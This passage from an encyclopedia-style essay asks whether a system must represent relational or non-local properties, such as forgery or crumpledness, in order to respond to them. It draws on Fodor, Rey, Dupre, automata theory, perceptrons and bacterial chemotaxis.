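# Must a system represent a property in order to be sensitive to it? The problem of relational and non-local properties

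## The question and the distinctions it needs

In the philosophy of mind and of cognitive science, the problem of relational and non-local properties is how a physical system, such as a brain or a machine, can respond to features of the world that have no direct physical effect on it. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Georges Rey and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn hold that a system can do this only by representing those features. On their view, something inside the system must stand for the feature and be capable of getting it wrong. Their critics think that simpler mechanisms that don't represent the features are often enough.

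A thermostat's sensitivity to temperature is easy to explain. In older models, a strip of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands more than the other, and the bending opens or closes the circuit that controls the furnace. The strip responds only to its own temperature. It is harder to explain how a shop assistant can detect a forged banknote, because whether a note is forged depends on who printed it, where, and with what authority, perhaps years ago and in another country. When she handles the note, she has only the light it reflects and its pressure on her skin to go on, and a good enough forgery would produce the same light and pressure. Yet people do sort good notes from bad, at least well enough for shops to go on taking cash.

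Paintings raise the same puzzle. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, consider the art historian Bernard Berenson, who could tell a genuine Leonardo by looking. Saying that he picked up the property of being a Leonardo, or that he was sensitive to authenticity, only states the ability that needs explaining. The same kind of explanation could be given for any perceptual feat (people recognise shoes by picking up the property of being a shoe), so it explains none of them.

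### Sensitivity and its range

A system is sensitive to a property if, in a suitable range of situations, its responses would depend on whether the property is present. The definition concerns what would happen, so a smoke alarm is sensitive to smoke even in a house that never burns. Gabe Dupre, in a review of Rey's book *Representation of Language*, uses a similar idea to explain how the mind can be sensitive to things nobody ever encounters, such as perfect cubes, because it would respond in a certain way if one turned up.

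Whether a system is sensitive to a property depends on what counts as a "suitable range" of cases. Suppose the assistant tests a note by holding it up to the light and looking for a watermark. In a town where every forger uses a photocopier, her responses differ according to whether the note is a forgery. Then a forger with a proper paper mill moves in, and they no longer do, although nothing about her has changed. She is sensitive to forgery only if the range leaves out the better fakes. The thermostat is likewise sensitive to the temperature of the room across ordinary winter evenings, but anyone who holds a candle under it can make it shut off the furnace while the room freezes.

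Sensitivity becomes trivial if the range of situations considered is too narrow. In a shop where all the forgeries happened to have torn corners, a machine that rejects any note with a torn corner would count as sensitive to forgery. If the range is too wide, nothing can be sensitive to forgery, including people. Such a range would include pairs of cases in which only the note's history differs and everything that ever reaches the system is the same. Chance aside, a physical system that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will respond in the same way. A claim of sensitivity is therefore incomplete until it specifies which situations count, and a fair comparison between a person and a machine has to use the same situations for both.

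### Local, relational, non-local, abstruse

A local property is a physical property of the stimulus where and when it meets the system, such as the warmth of a mug against the palm. A thing has a relational property only by standing in some relation to other things. For example, a plate can be the larger of two only if there is another plate. A non-local property depends on distant, past or widely spread facts, so no single place or moment of the input determines it. Whether a bus is late, for instance, depends on a timetable and a clock as well as on the bus.

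Rey calls a property "abstruse" if it cannot itself cause anything in a detector. Numbers and shapes are the standard cases, according to a review of Rey's 2020 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. No road sign is a perfect triangle, because its corners are rounded and its edges look ragged under a lens, but drivers still see a triangle.

Relational and non-local properties overlap, but some properties belong to only one class. Being a forgery is both relational and non-local. A rope's length is non-local, because no single point on the rope settles it, but it isn't relational, because the rope would have that length even if nothing else existed. Which of two weights on a balance is heavier is a relational matter, but it can be detected locally, from the tilt of the beam.

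Properties also differ in whether they appear in laws of nature. Fodor's example in 1986, which Silvers (1989) discusses in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, was the property of being a crumpled shirt. A crumpled shirt is a physical object, but no law of physics is about crumpled shirts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already made the point with the phrase "is my grandmother's favorite metal". If the metal is gold, the laws about gold would still hold if the grandmother came to prefer silver, so they are not laws about her favorite metal, even while the two descriptions pick out the same stuff. Verbs are a stranger case, because on Rey's view a verb cannot cause anything by virtue of being a verb, and arguably being a verb is not even a physical property. An account of how people recognize crumpled shirts might therefore not explain how they recognize verbs.

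### Transducers

Any account of perception needs transducers, components that turn a local physical property into an internal signal by physical law, without inference. Dupre, in *Correspondence and Construction*, lists some properties that transducers in living things respond to: the wavelength, intensity and polarisation of light, the chemical structure of odorants, and pressure on the skin.

The usual technical definition of a transducer is looser and includes anything that converts information from one physical form to another. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that a whole person would then be a transducer for shoes, for sentences, or in Berenson's case for Leonardos, which would bring back the empty explanation. They instead count a system as a transducer for a property P only if it has some state that occurs whenever P does, and only if this would still hold when P occurred without whatever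 normally accompanies it.

Checking the latter condition takes an intervention, in which an experimenter deliberately changes one factor to see what else changes. The arrangement of objects in a room and the pattern of light coming from them normally go together. A hologram supplies the light without the objects, and the viewer still sees objects. If the lamp is switched off instead, the objects remain but the viewer sees nothing. So the eye transduces properties of the light, and the viewer learns the layout of the room through them.

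It follows that a transducer for P is not subject to illusions about P. Such illusions arise when a system detects P through another property that usually accompanies it, and one occurs without the other. A transducer for P does not rely on another property in this way. This does not make it infallible in any deep sense. As Fodor and Pylyshyn concede, the condition holds only in normal circumstances, since a dead animal transduces nothing. It also depends on the range of situations considered.

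Being a forgery fails the test. Light from a forged note has the property of coming from a forged note, just as light from a shoe has the property of coming from a shoe. But a dummy shoe that structures the light in the same way looks the same as a real one. The source of the light affects the eye only through properties such as the light's wavelength and intensity.

### What "represents" can mean

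In the weakest sense of "represent", an internal state represents a property if it varies with the property, so that someone could infer the property from the state. "Encoding" is a better name for this. Researchers test for encoding in artificial neural networks with a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal activity.

The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of representation on a relation of this kind, which he called indication. Marco Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, describes how the definition changed. In the original version, a state V indicates a target T if and only if P(T | V) = 1, meaning that the target is certain given the state. Very few states meet this condition. If forged notes and genuine notes that have been through the wash set off the same state, that state strictly indicates only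 "forged or washed". Dretske later required only that P(T | V) > P(T), so that the state raises the probability of the target, and added that the system must have recruited the state because it does so. Suppose that 1% of all notes are forged, but 60% of notes with a waxy feel are. An internal state that waxy notes set off then indicates forgery, although 40% of waxy notes are genuine.

One thing can vary with another without representing it. The level of the sea varies with the position of the moon, as Facchin remarks, but the sea does not represent the moon.

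A more demanding sense of "represents" requires the system to use the state as a stand-in for the property. Dupre compares mental representations with the map of the London Underground. A traveller at Shepherd's Bush who wants to reach Elephant & Castle cannot see how the lines connect, so she uses the map as a stand-in for the network and changes at Oxford Circus. Similarly, an animal with suitable internal stand-ins can run from predators, whereas without them it could respond only to light and sound.

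William Ramsey, another philosopher of cognitive science, turned this requirement into what he called the job description challenge (2007). On Facchin's account, anyone who posits a representation must explain both what the state is about and how it functions as a representation inside the system. Many detectors do not function as representations. When the firing pin of a gun touches the cartridge, someone has typically pulled the trigger, so the pin's position indicates the trigger's position, and gunmakers include the pin for that reason. But the pin is only a link in a causal chain, as are the metal strip in a thermostat and the light-sensitive cells in a smoke detector. Anyone who counts these parts as representations must also count everything else that reliably varies with its surroundings, and adds nothing to what an engineer already understands about the device.

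Philosophers usually try to meet the challenge by analogy, arguing that a state does a representation's job if it works inside the system much as a map works for a traveller. But Facchin argues that some plain detectors satisfy even the strictest available account of map-like states, and he concludes that those map-like states fail the challenge too. One could equally conclude that a few detectors do more than people had thought.

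The strongest use of "represents" adds content, which is what would have to be the case for the state to be accurate. Unlike the sea's response to the moon, a state with content can be wrong. Philosophers call a state's being about something intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* illustrates what is puzzling about it with a woman named Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist. She may never have seen him. Her belief is internal to her, yet it seems essential to the belief that it concerns somebody far away. This combination also makes representation an attractive answer to the puzzle about the banknote. A brain state is local, so it can move a hand, but its content can concern a printing works in another country.

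Once we have said how a system uses a state, it isn't obvious how much we add by saying that the state has content. Suppose someone measures a window with a piece of string and takes the string to a shop to buy curtain fabric, but rain shrinks it on the way. We could say that the string is now inaccurate about the window, or only that it is shorter and will lead to a curtain that doesn't fit. Frances Egan calls content a "gloss". On this view, which the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies to language, talk of content helps theorists describe what a system does in its surroundings but isn't needed to explain how the system works. Rey thinks the explanation does need it. Because the dispute is about content, it is clearest to use "representation" only for a state that a system uses as a stand-in for something and that can be accurate or inaccurate about it.

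### One banknote, three questions

Whether a system must represent a property in order to be sensitive to it is then really three questions:

1. Must something inside the system vary with the property?
2. Must that something be a representation?
3. Must it be a representation of that very property?

Suppose a ticket machine shines ultraviolet light on each banknote. Ordinary paper usually contains brighteners that glow under this light, and banknote paper does not. A photocell turns the glow into a current, and a strong enough current trips a lever that pushes the note back out. The forgeries that people in the town actually feed into the machine are all on ordinary paper, and across those forgeries the machine is sensitive to forgery.

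If the machine returns forgeries and keeps genuine notes, something inside it must vary with whether the note is a forgery. Here that is the current. But there is little reason to call the current a representation, since it trips the lever much as a trigger releases a firing pin. If it does represent something, the most natural candidate is the glow. When a forger switches to paper without brighteners, the machine keeps the fake, but the current has not misrepresented the glow, because there was none. The current is in error only if we take it to be about forgery, and nothing in the workings of the machine forces us to do so.

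The shop assistant differs from the machine in at least one way, because she thinks "this is a forgery", and that thought is false if the note is genuine. This doesn't show that she needed the thought to be sensitive to forgery, since the machine detects a narrow range of fakes without it.

Defenders of representation can reply that the range is narrow for a reason. Rey's guiding principle, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is that "intentionality is needed where mere transduction gives out". Dupre gives a fuller test, on which one may posit a representation when an organism behaves differently in different surroundings, differences at its sense organs do not adequately explain this, and features of the more distant surroundings do. The bacterium *E. coli* moves differently in different chemical gradients, but the chemicals acting on its receptors over short periods explain its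 movements, so there is no reason to posit a representation. A creature that moved at random would meet the second condition but not the third, because its surroundings would not explain its behavior either. A person who reaches for a coffee cup meets all three. The same retinal image fits a small cup nearby or a larger one farther off, yet the hand goes to where the cup is.

Dupre presents this reasoning as an inference to the best explanation, and he says that representation is not the only possible explanation. This is weaker than claiming that a system must represent a property in order to be sensitive to it. An opponent can accept everything about the hand and the cup and still look for a surrogate, meaning anything that might play the role of a representation of the property without being one. The candidates are quantities stored from earlier input, proxies (local properties that usually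 accompany the target, like the glow of the paper), special-purpose devices on which a relation acts directly, probabilistic inference, and internal structure without content.

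## The argument that detectors are not enough

The case for representation begins with physics: a banknote's history does not physically reach the shop assistant who handles the note. Fodor, Pylyshyn and Rey each start from here and end at internal representation. They word the steps differently, but the reasoning they share runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing affects what a physical system does except its own physical state and the local physical properties of its input.
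2. Some physical systems, people among them, are sensitive to properties that are not local or that appear in no law of physics.
3. So something must connect those properties with the systems' responses.
4. The best candidate for the connection, or the only one, is an internal state that represents the property.
5. So those systems represent those properties.

The linguist Adger (2021), in *What are Linguistic Representations?*, reports Rey's version of this argument. Rey holds that only local physical properties can act on a brain, and that abstruse properties are neither local nor physical. He appeals to intentionality to explain how a brain can still be sensitive to them.

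Neither side disputes the first step, which is a matter of physics. The second is an observation about behaviour, and like every claim of sensitivity it means little until someone specifies which situations count. The third follows from those two but commits us to very little, because the connection between the property and the behaviour need not lie wholly inside the system. The ticket machine catches forgeries by the glow of their paper, so forgery is connected with the lever partly because the town's forgers buy ordinary paper.

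The argument therefore depends on its fourth step, which is an inference to the best explanation. Campbell (1990) points out in *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* that even if psychological theories with representations predicted behaviour better than every theory without them, this might only show that nobody had been clever enough to construct the right rival. To show that representations are the only explanation, rather than the best one available, one would have to rule out rivals that nobody has thought of, and defenders usually offer something weaker. Rey (2001), in a chapter on Fodor in *A Companion to Analytic Philosophy*, writes that it is difficult to see how a physical mechanism could be sensitive to such a wide range of arbitrary properties without inference and hypothesis testing. That difficulty is some evidence that no mechanism could, but the evidence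 weakens each time someone builds a mechanism that nobody had foreseen.

### Paper clips and crumpled shirts

Fodor gave his version of the argument in *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), which answers a worry about where representation stops. Fodor explains what people do by what they represent, as everyone ordinarily does. In an example from Rey's chapter, someone heads south because they want water and think there is some there. But people talk this way about almost anything. *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science* (Knoll 2015) gives examples: water seeks its own level, sunflowers follow the sun, and electrons try to fill their valence shells.

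Someone who grants beliefs to the thirsty traveller may find it hard to deny them to a dog, then to a paramecium (a single-celled pond organism that swims away from harmful chemicals), then to a thermostat. Even a bent paper clip could be said to "want" to spring back, and as Silvers describes the objection, we end up with no good reason to deny beliefs to paper clips.

To stop the slide, Fodor looked at the laws that connect a creature with its surroundings. A property is nomic (from the Greek word for law) if things fall under a law of nature because they have it. Light intensity is nomic, since there are laws about how light of a given intensity affects the pigments in an eye. Being a crumpled shirt is nonnomic, since it figures in no law.

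Fodor then contrasts two situations, which he calls "primal scenes". In the simpler one, a law connects a property of the stimulus to the creature's behaviour. For instance, a strong enough acid in the water makes a paramecium back away and turn. The acid and the law explain the movement, so we don't need to suppose that the paramecium represents acid.

A person, Ruth, picks the crumpled shirt out of a pile and irons it. If being a crumpled shirt figures in no laws, no law can connect that property to the ironing, so Fodor puts a representational state between them. The shirt reflects light with various nomic properties, which affect her eyes according to law. She infers from the result that the shirt is crumpled, and representing it as crumpled leads her, by a psychological law, to iron it. The nonnomic property enters the explanation as the content of her representational state. Paramecia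 and paper clips respond only to nomic properties, so we can explain everything they do without representational states.

Pylyshyn makes nearly the same claim in different terms. He holds that a creature needs representations if it responds to "nonprojectable" properties. A property is projectable if learning something about some of the things that have it gives us reason to expect the same of the rest. Being copper is projectable, because if one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next probably will too, whereas finding that one thing in a burglar's bag conducts electricity tells us very little about the next thing in the bag. Laws justify such predictions, so the projectable properties are more or less the nomic ones, and Campbell treats the two claims as a single argument.

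Fodor's distinction between nomic and nonnomic properties depends on which laws count. According to Rey, Fodor accepts laws outside physics and assumes that they hold only when nothing interferes. Suppose a psychologist finds that, other things being equal, people on their way to job interviews iron crumpled shirts. If that is a law, the property of being a crumpled shirt figures in it and is therefore nomic after all. Fodor can answer that the law concerns people who *take* a shirt to be crumpled. They will iron a smooth shirt that they have mistaken for a crumpled one, and they will leave a crumpled one alone if they haven't noticed the creases. That answer seems right, but he can give it only by appealing to what people represent, and he wanted to use the distinction to determine who represents.

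### Where transduction gives out

Rey instead draws the boundary at what a detector could pick up, whether or not the property figures in any law. He holds that "intentionality is needed where mere transduction gives out." Suppose a waiter sees seven people come in and pushes two tables together. The number seven cannot cause him to do this, but a state of his brain that represents the number can move his arms. On the reconstruction in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, if we are very sensitive to a property that cannot cause anything, we appear to be sensitive to representations of the property and not to the property itself.

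A better sense organ would not help with such a property. Rey's main example is the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs, each with a wedge missing, in which viewers see a white triangle lying over the discs. The page has no triangle on it, not even three lines, so a triangle detector, however well made, could not explain what viewers see by responding to one.

A turnstile poses a problem for the principle. Suppose each visitor's push moves a ratchet forward by one tooth, and the gate locks at the seventh. The gate is sensitive to whether seven people have gone through, but every event inside it is one piece of metal pushing another. Rey could say that the ratchet's position represents the number of visitors, but then ordinary machinery is full of representations and the problem of the paper clips returns. Or he could say that the gate responds only to individual pushes. In that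 case a mechanism can be sensitive to an abstruse property without representing it, and we need some further reason to treat the waiter differently. People also disagree about which properties are abstruse. Adger, for instance, accuses Rey of begging the question by assuming that grammatical properties are.

### Depth from a tiled floor

Dupre's test for positing a representation draws on Fodor's 1986 paper and later work by the philosophers Tyler Burge and Nicholas Shea. Its three conditions are that behaviour varies with the surroundings, that distant features of those surroundings explain the variation, and that stimulation of the sense organs does not explain it. One of his main examples is depth perception.

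Suppose a man is looking down a hall with a checkerboard floor. The tiles near him project large, sharply divided images onto his retina, and those farther off project smaller ones that blur together. Dupre points out that no law guarantees that this gradient in size and sharpness comes from a floor. An upright board with large, crisp squares at the bottom and small, smudged ones at the top could project the same image. The man's visual system still represents a floor because it follows what Burge calls a formation principle, a rule that leads from patterns of stimulation to perceptual representations. The rule generally works because evenly textured surfaces, such as tiles and pebble beaches, are common. It also explains why a skilful painting can give an illusion of depth.

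The man's behaviour varies with his surroundings, because he walks farther when the glove is farther away. On Dupre's reasoning, the image on his retina cannot adequately explain why he stopped where he did, since the same image is consistent with several distances. The actual distance can explain it, because he stopped where the glove was. So some state in him represents the distance, in a form that can guide his legs.

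Yet we need to explain both why he walked twelve paces and why twelve paces brought him to the glove. The retinal image, together with the rule in his visual system, seems enough to explain the twelve paces. If he had faced the board, he would have set off in the same way and hit it. Only the arrival depends on the real distance. A critic could therefore explain the walking by the image, and the arrival by the fact that in halls like this one such images usually come from floors, without appealing to representation.

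Dupre answers that stimulation adequately explains behaviour only if a law connects the two, and he looks for a mismatch between them as a sign that there is no such law. The man in the hall shows the mismatch in both directions. The same image may lead him to walk, throw a ball or stay put, depending on what he wants. If he tilts his head, the image changes, but he still walks the same twelve paces.

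In a footnote, Dupre adds that laws in his sense do not chain together. Psychologists may find laws leading from stimulation to representation, and others from representation to behaviour, without there being any law from stimulation to behaviour. He needs this proviso because, if such laws did chain, every lawful account of how representations arise and affect behaviour would supply a law from stimulation to behaviour, and no creature with lawful representations would pass his test.

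His test also gives a different verdict from Fodor's on this example. Distance figures in many laws, such as the law of gravitation, so it is a nomic property. Fodor's test would therefore seem to group an animal that responded only to distance, size and motion with the paramecium, as lacking representations. The same would apply to a bee that works out where it is from the angles between three landmarks, which Dupre counts among the clearest cases of representation. His test handles such animals better because it depends on whether a law leads from stimulation to the response, regardless of whether the distant property figures in other laws.

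### Could a nomic property always do instead?

On Fodor's account, a crumpled shirt affects Ruth only through nomic properties of the light. So whenever she irons a shirt because it is crumpled, some pattern of light, given the state of her brain, was enough to make her iron it. We could explain her action by saying that light with pattern L struck her eyes while her brain was in state B, and leave crumpledness out. If we can always do this, then we never need to cite a nonnomic property to explain behavior, and people's responses to such properties give us no special reason to posit representations. The objection is awkward for Fodor because he himself assumes that only local physical properties and the system's own state can affect what it does, which guarantees that we can always cite those instead.

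Campbell also considers whether the argument may be circular. The lock on a landlady's front door opens for her key and for no other key in the street. Being the landlady's key is a nonnomic property if anything is, so by Fodor's standard the lock seems to need representations. Fodor would surely say that the lock responds only to the key's shape, but by the same reasoning Ruth's eyes respond only to the pattern of the light. We then need a reason to say that she responds to the shirt's crumpledness while the lock responds only to shape. If the reason is that she represents the shirt as crumpled and the lock represents nothing, we have to know which systems represent before we can tell which respond to nonnomic properties. Silvers likewise concluded that counterexamples left Fodor's case for the distinction inconclusive.

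Varying a key's shape and ownership separately can show that the lock responds to shape rather than ownership. If a locksmith copies the landlady's key for a burglar, the copy also opens the door. If the locksmith files a tooth off the original, it still belongs to the landlady but no longer opens the door.

We can vary what reaches Ruth's senses while the shirt stays crumpled. We can dim the lamp, fit a red bulb, turn the shirt inside out, hand it to her in the dark, or have her brother describe it over the telephone from another town. In every case she decides that it needs ironing. The patterns at her eyes, fingers and ears have no simple physical property in common, but they all come from a crumpled shirt. We can find this out without assuming that Ruth represents anything.

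So responding to a nonnomic property can be evidence of representation, but it is a poor definition of it. It also doesn't give Fodor the sharp division he wanted between people and paper clips. Ruth will reach for the shirt in a good enough painting too, and her brother may be lying. Like the lock, she follows the property only over a limited range of situations, and although her range is much wider, the difference is one of degree.

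The telephone call also shows what is wrong with citing only patterns of stimulation. We can easily replace "crumpled" with such a pattern in a single explanation, but to replace it in every explanation we would need a list: light of pattern L1, or of pattern L2, or a certain roughness under the fingers, or the sound of the brother's sentence, or the sound of its Portuguese translation if Ruth knows Portuguese. The list has no natural end, and we can't work out the next item from the earlier ones. Someone who knows that Ruth irons crumpled shirts can predict what she will do with one she has never seen, which someone who has only the list can't do.

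Fodor's 1974 paper *Special Sciences* had defended general descriptions of this kind. One of its examples was the economic law that bad money drives out good. People exchange money as shell beads, as paper notes or by signing a cheque, and it would be astonishing if these all shared a physical property that could replace "money" in the law. As Rey explains the view, a kind that figures in a genuine law does not reduce to a finite list of lower-level kinds, even though Fodor presumes that nothing changes at the higher level without some change at the lower level.

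The comparison with money isn't quite fair to the objector, though. Money figures in a law of economics, whereas Fodor chose crumpled shirts because they figure in no law, so the list doesn't leave out a law about them. It does leave out a generalization about people, roughly that those who want to look smart and take their shirt to be crumpled tend to iron it. This omission gives us a reason to believe Ruth has a state that all the different stimuli produce and that leads to ironing whichever of them produced it.

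Rey's chapter describes two further facts about people that a list of detectors seems even less able to explain. People can pick things out under descriptions of any complexity, such as the crumpled shirt of the thief who stole the cat that chased the rat. And anyone who can tell when John loves Mary can also tell when Mary loves John. An engineer could build a separate detector for each of a thousand nonnomic properties, but a person can respond to a new one as soon as someone describes it to her, which suggests that she puts the description together from parts she already has. This argument is stronger than the one from crumpled shirts alone, but its conclusion is narrower. It supports representation in creatures that can respond to indefinitely many such properties, and leaves open what a creature needs in order to respond to just one.

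### A common state, with or without content

Suppose that all the routes to ironing pass through a single kind of state in Ruth. Saying that this state is about the shirt is a further step. We could instead call it state 41, and record that these stimuli produce it and that, together with a wish to look smart, it leads to ironing. Campbell considers whether psychology could likewise use only uninterpreted formulae, symbols identified by their form and given no meaning. When he plays chess against a computer, he may explain a move by saying that it thought he would double his rooks. He doesn't believe that it thought anything, and he notes that its behaviour has some explanation that doesn't mention thoughts.

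Knoll traces the worry to the computational theory of mind. On that theory, thinking is computation, which operates on the form of internal states regardless of what they are about (their content). If we changed the content but kept the forms, the explanation would seem to work just as well. Knoll accepts what the philosopher Michael Devitt called "Pylyshyn's Razor", the rule that we should drop content from an explanation wherever we can do so without losing explanatory power.

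The rule leads Knoll to a position between the two camps. Some psychological processes are encapsulated, meaning they draw on limited information whatever else the person knows. For example, in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines whose arrowheads point in different directions still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Knoll argues that we can explain many encapsulated processes, including early stages of perception, as computations without content.

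Other processes are isotropic, meaning that anything the person knows might make a difference to them. Ruth's judgment about the shirt is an example. If she learns that her brother is a practical joker, his call no longer convinces her. If she learns that the lamp casts odd shadows, she looks again by daylight. Since anything she learns can change the state's causes and effects, we can't identify the state by listing them. On Knoll's view, we have to identify such states by their content, here that the shirt is crumpled, which stays the same throughout. A defender of uninterpreted formulae may reply that the form of the state also stays the same, at least within one person. It is less clear what form Ruth and her brother would have to share for both to think that the shirt is crumpled.

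The tiled floor is a harder case for the defender of content. A fixed rule determines the number of paces from the gradient on the man's retina. If the process is encapsulated, Knoll's reasoning would let us describe it as a computation that takes in a gradient and puts out a quantity that controls his legs. Dupre would object that this doesn't explain why the quantity brings him to the glove. But a critic can explain that by adding only that the quantity rises and falls with the distance in halls with real floors. The quantity then encodes distance, which is less than representing it.

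## What must vary inside the system: memory and stored quantities

It can be proved that if a system is sensitive to a property, some internal state of the system must vary with that property. So even a critic who explains the man's walk down the tiled hall without representations has to grant that something in him varies with the distance to the glove. The general conclusion is weak when the system can respond at once, but stronger when the input arrives over time, because we can then work out how much the system has to store.

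### An inequality about information

The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much we learn about one thing, on average, by finding out another. Suppose half the banknotes a shop assistant receives are forged. Before she judges a note, we have one bit of uncertainty about whether it is forged, the same as for a fair coin toss. If she is right about nine out of ten forged notes and nine out of ten genuine ones, learning her verdict reduces our uncertainty to about 0.47 bits. The mutual information between forgery and her verdict is the difference, about 0.53 bits. If she decided by tossing a coin instead of looking at the note, the mutual information would be zero.

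Now call the property P, the response R and the internal state S, and suppose that P makes a difference to R only through S. Someone who already knows S then learns nothing more about P from R. Writing I(P;R) for the mutual information between P and R, it follows that

I(P;R) ≤ I(P;S).

To see why, suppose we learn both S and R. If we learn S first, we gain I(P;S) bits about the property, and R then adds nothing. If we learn R first, we gain I(P;R) bits, and S may then add more. The total is the same in either order, so I(P;S) must be at least as large as I(P;R). Some state of the assistant's brain must therefore carry at least 0.53 bits about forgery before she speaks.

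The inequality applies even to the properties that Rey calls abstruse, because it requires only a statistical connection. The number seven can't physically act on anything, but if a waiter reliably joins two tables for parties of seven and not for parties of six, something in him differs between the two cases.

So something inside the system must vary with the property. This gives very little support to the view that sensitivity requires representation, because the response itself may be the only thing that varies. For example, a wooden door that sticks in damp weather is sensitive to damp. The state that varies is the width of the wood, which also makes the door stick.

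The inequality also doesn't single out the property we are interested in. In the ticket machine, forgery affects the current only through the glow of the paper, so by the same reasoning the current carries at least as much information about the glow as about forgery. This holds whenever a system detects something distant through something nearby, so we can't show that a state is about the distant thing by measuring how much information it carries.

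### When the input is gone before the response

The door responds while the damp is still there, but a waiter who hears an order at the table and repeats it in the kitchen two minutes later is responding to a sound that has died away. If the cook makes the right dish, something must have preserved the difference between an order for soup and one for salad in the meantime. It might be a notepad rather than the waiter's brain, but then we have to count the notepad as part of the system.

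How much a system must store depends on what it will need later. The mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode made this precise in the late 1950s for a device that reads symbols one at a time and must report, whenever we stop it, whether the string so far has a certain property. If adding the same ending to two strings can give one of them the property and not the other, the device must be in different states after reading the two original strings, because from a single state the same ending would lead to the same report. If no ending does this, the device can use the same state for both.

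Two strings belong to the same group when no ending, added to both, puts one in the language and leaves the other out. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, the number of groups is the smallest number of states with which a deterministic device can recognize the language. If there are infinitely many groups, no device with a finite number of states can recognize it.

Changing any one digit of a binary string changes whether it contains an odd number of 1s, so even 999,999 digits of a million-digit string don't settle the answer. It's hard to think of a less local property. Yet a system that reads the digits one at a time needs only two states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far", because nothing else about the digits it has read can affect a later answer. A lamp with a pull cord works this way. If the lamp is off at first, it is on after any odd number of pulls, and its being on is both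 the memory and the response.

Checking whether brackets are balanced is much harder. A string such as (()()) is balanced because each opening bracket has a matching closing one. Three closing brackets complete a string that starts with three opening brackets, but not one that starts with four. Any two different numbers of opening brackets can be distinguished in this way, so each number needs its own state, and no finite number of states is enough. A real device can therefore check nesting only up to some depth. For nesting up to seven deep, it needs nine states: one for each depth from zero to seven, and one for strings that already contain an unmatched closing bracket or have exceeded that depth.

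If round and square brackets both occur and have to match, the device must also store the order in which they opened. There are 2ⁿ different strings of n opening brackets, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. After ten opening brackets, a device that handles one kind needs to store only the count, while a device that handles two kinds must distinguish 1,024 possible strings.

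Behaviour over time can thus force a system to encode a particular quantity. Anyone who understood a working bracket checker could read the depth off its state. But the checker needn't store the depth as a numeral. It could use a pile of plates, adding one at each opening bracket and removing one at each closing bracket. We can't tell by counting states whether the pile represents the depth.

### Detectors that each cover part of an image

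Some properties are spread over space instead of time. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied these in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their perceptron classifies images made of dots. Each of its detectors covers some of the dots. The perceptron multiplies each detector's output by a fixed weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold.

Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can tell whether the number of black dots in an image is odd only if at least one detector covers every dot in the image. Adding smaller detectors or improving the weights can't make up for the lack of such a detector. Similarly, to tell whether a figure is connected, or all in one piece, a perceptron needs at least one detector whose coverage grows without limit as the image grows.

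When each detector covers only a small patch, we can prove the result about connectedness with a simple drawing of three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one. If the uprights go different ways, the bars form a single winding line, like an S or its mirror image. If they go the same way, two of the bars form a closed loop and the third is separate. This gives four figures, two of them connected. We can make the bars long enough that no patch covers both ends.

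The perceptron's total for each figure is then a fixed amount, plus an amount that depends on the left end, plus an amount that depends on the right end. Each kind of left end occurs once in the connected pair and once in the disconnected pair, and so does each kind of right end. So the totals for the two pairs have the same sum. But if the perceptron classified all four figures correctly, both totals in the connected pair would exceed the threshold and neither total in the disconnected pair would, so the sums would differ.

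The proof covers only machines that add up all their detectors' outputs in a single step, so it gives limited support to the view that detectors are not enough. A machine that goes through the dots one at a time needs only a single bit of memory to work out whether the number of black dots is odd, and a network with more layers can do it too. Both use an intermediate state, such as "odd so far", that doesn't correspond to any particular patch of the image. The lamp with the pull cord also has such a state, and few people would say that the lamp represents anything.

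### Four seconds of memory in a bacterium

As the bacterium *E. coli* swims, it responds to whether the concentration of a chemical is rising or falling, although its input at any single moment does not determine which. Dupre sees no reason to attribute representations to the bacterium.

According to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, *E. coli* moves in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second. A tumble points the cell in a new direction. When the concentration of an attractant rises during a run, the cell suppresses tumbling, so runs in favourable directions last longer. To detect the rise, the cell has to compare the present concentration with a past one. Comparing the concentrations at its two ends wouldn't work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so every direction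 would register as an improvement.

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, found direct evidence of this in *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly switched the bacteria from one uniform concentration of attractant to another, so no direction was ever better than any other. A drop in concentration still made the cells tumble, and a rise made them swim more smoothly than usual.

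Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, worked out how far back the comparison reaches. They tethered *E. coli* cells and exposed them to brief pulses, sudden steps and gradual changes in concentration. Once they had allowed for thresholds, the responses fitted a rule. The cell gives positive weight to the concentration over the past second and negative weight to the concentration over the three seconds before that, and it responds to the difference. If we simplify by treating both weightings as plain averages, and the concentration rises by one unit per second, the first average equals the concentration half a second ago and the second equals the concentration two and a half seconds ago, so the difference is two units. If the concentration were constant, the difference would be zero, however high the concentration was.

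The memory is chemical. When an attractant binds to a receptor on the cell's surface, the receptor becomes less active, and the cell makes less of the signal that causes tumbling. An enzyme called CheR then gradually restores the receptor's activity by adding small chemical tags called methyl groups, while another enzyme, CheB, removes them. Each receptor has four sites for these tags, so its methylation level runs from 0 to 4, as *Nonequilibrium Enhances Adaptation Efficiency of Stochastic Biochemical Systems* explains. Because the enzymes are slow, the methylation level reflects the concentration a few seconds ago, whereas binding reflects the current concentration. The cell compares the two through the receptor's activity, which depends on both.

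Segall, Block and Berg also tested mutants that could neither add nor remove the tags. These cells weighted the past second much as normal cells do, but they made no short-term comparison with what came before. After a small step in concentration, they did not return to their usual behaviour over periods of up to 12 seconds.

### The desert ant's way home

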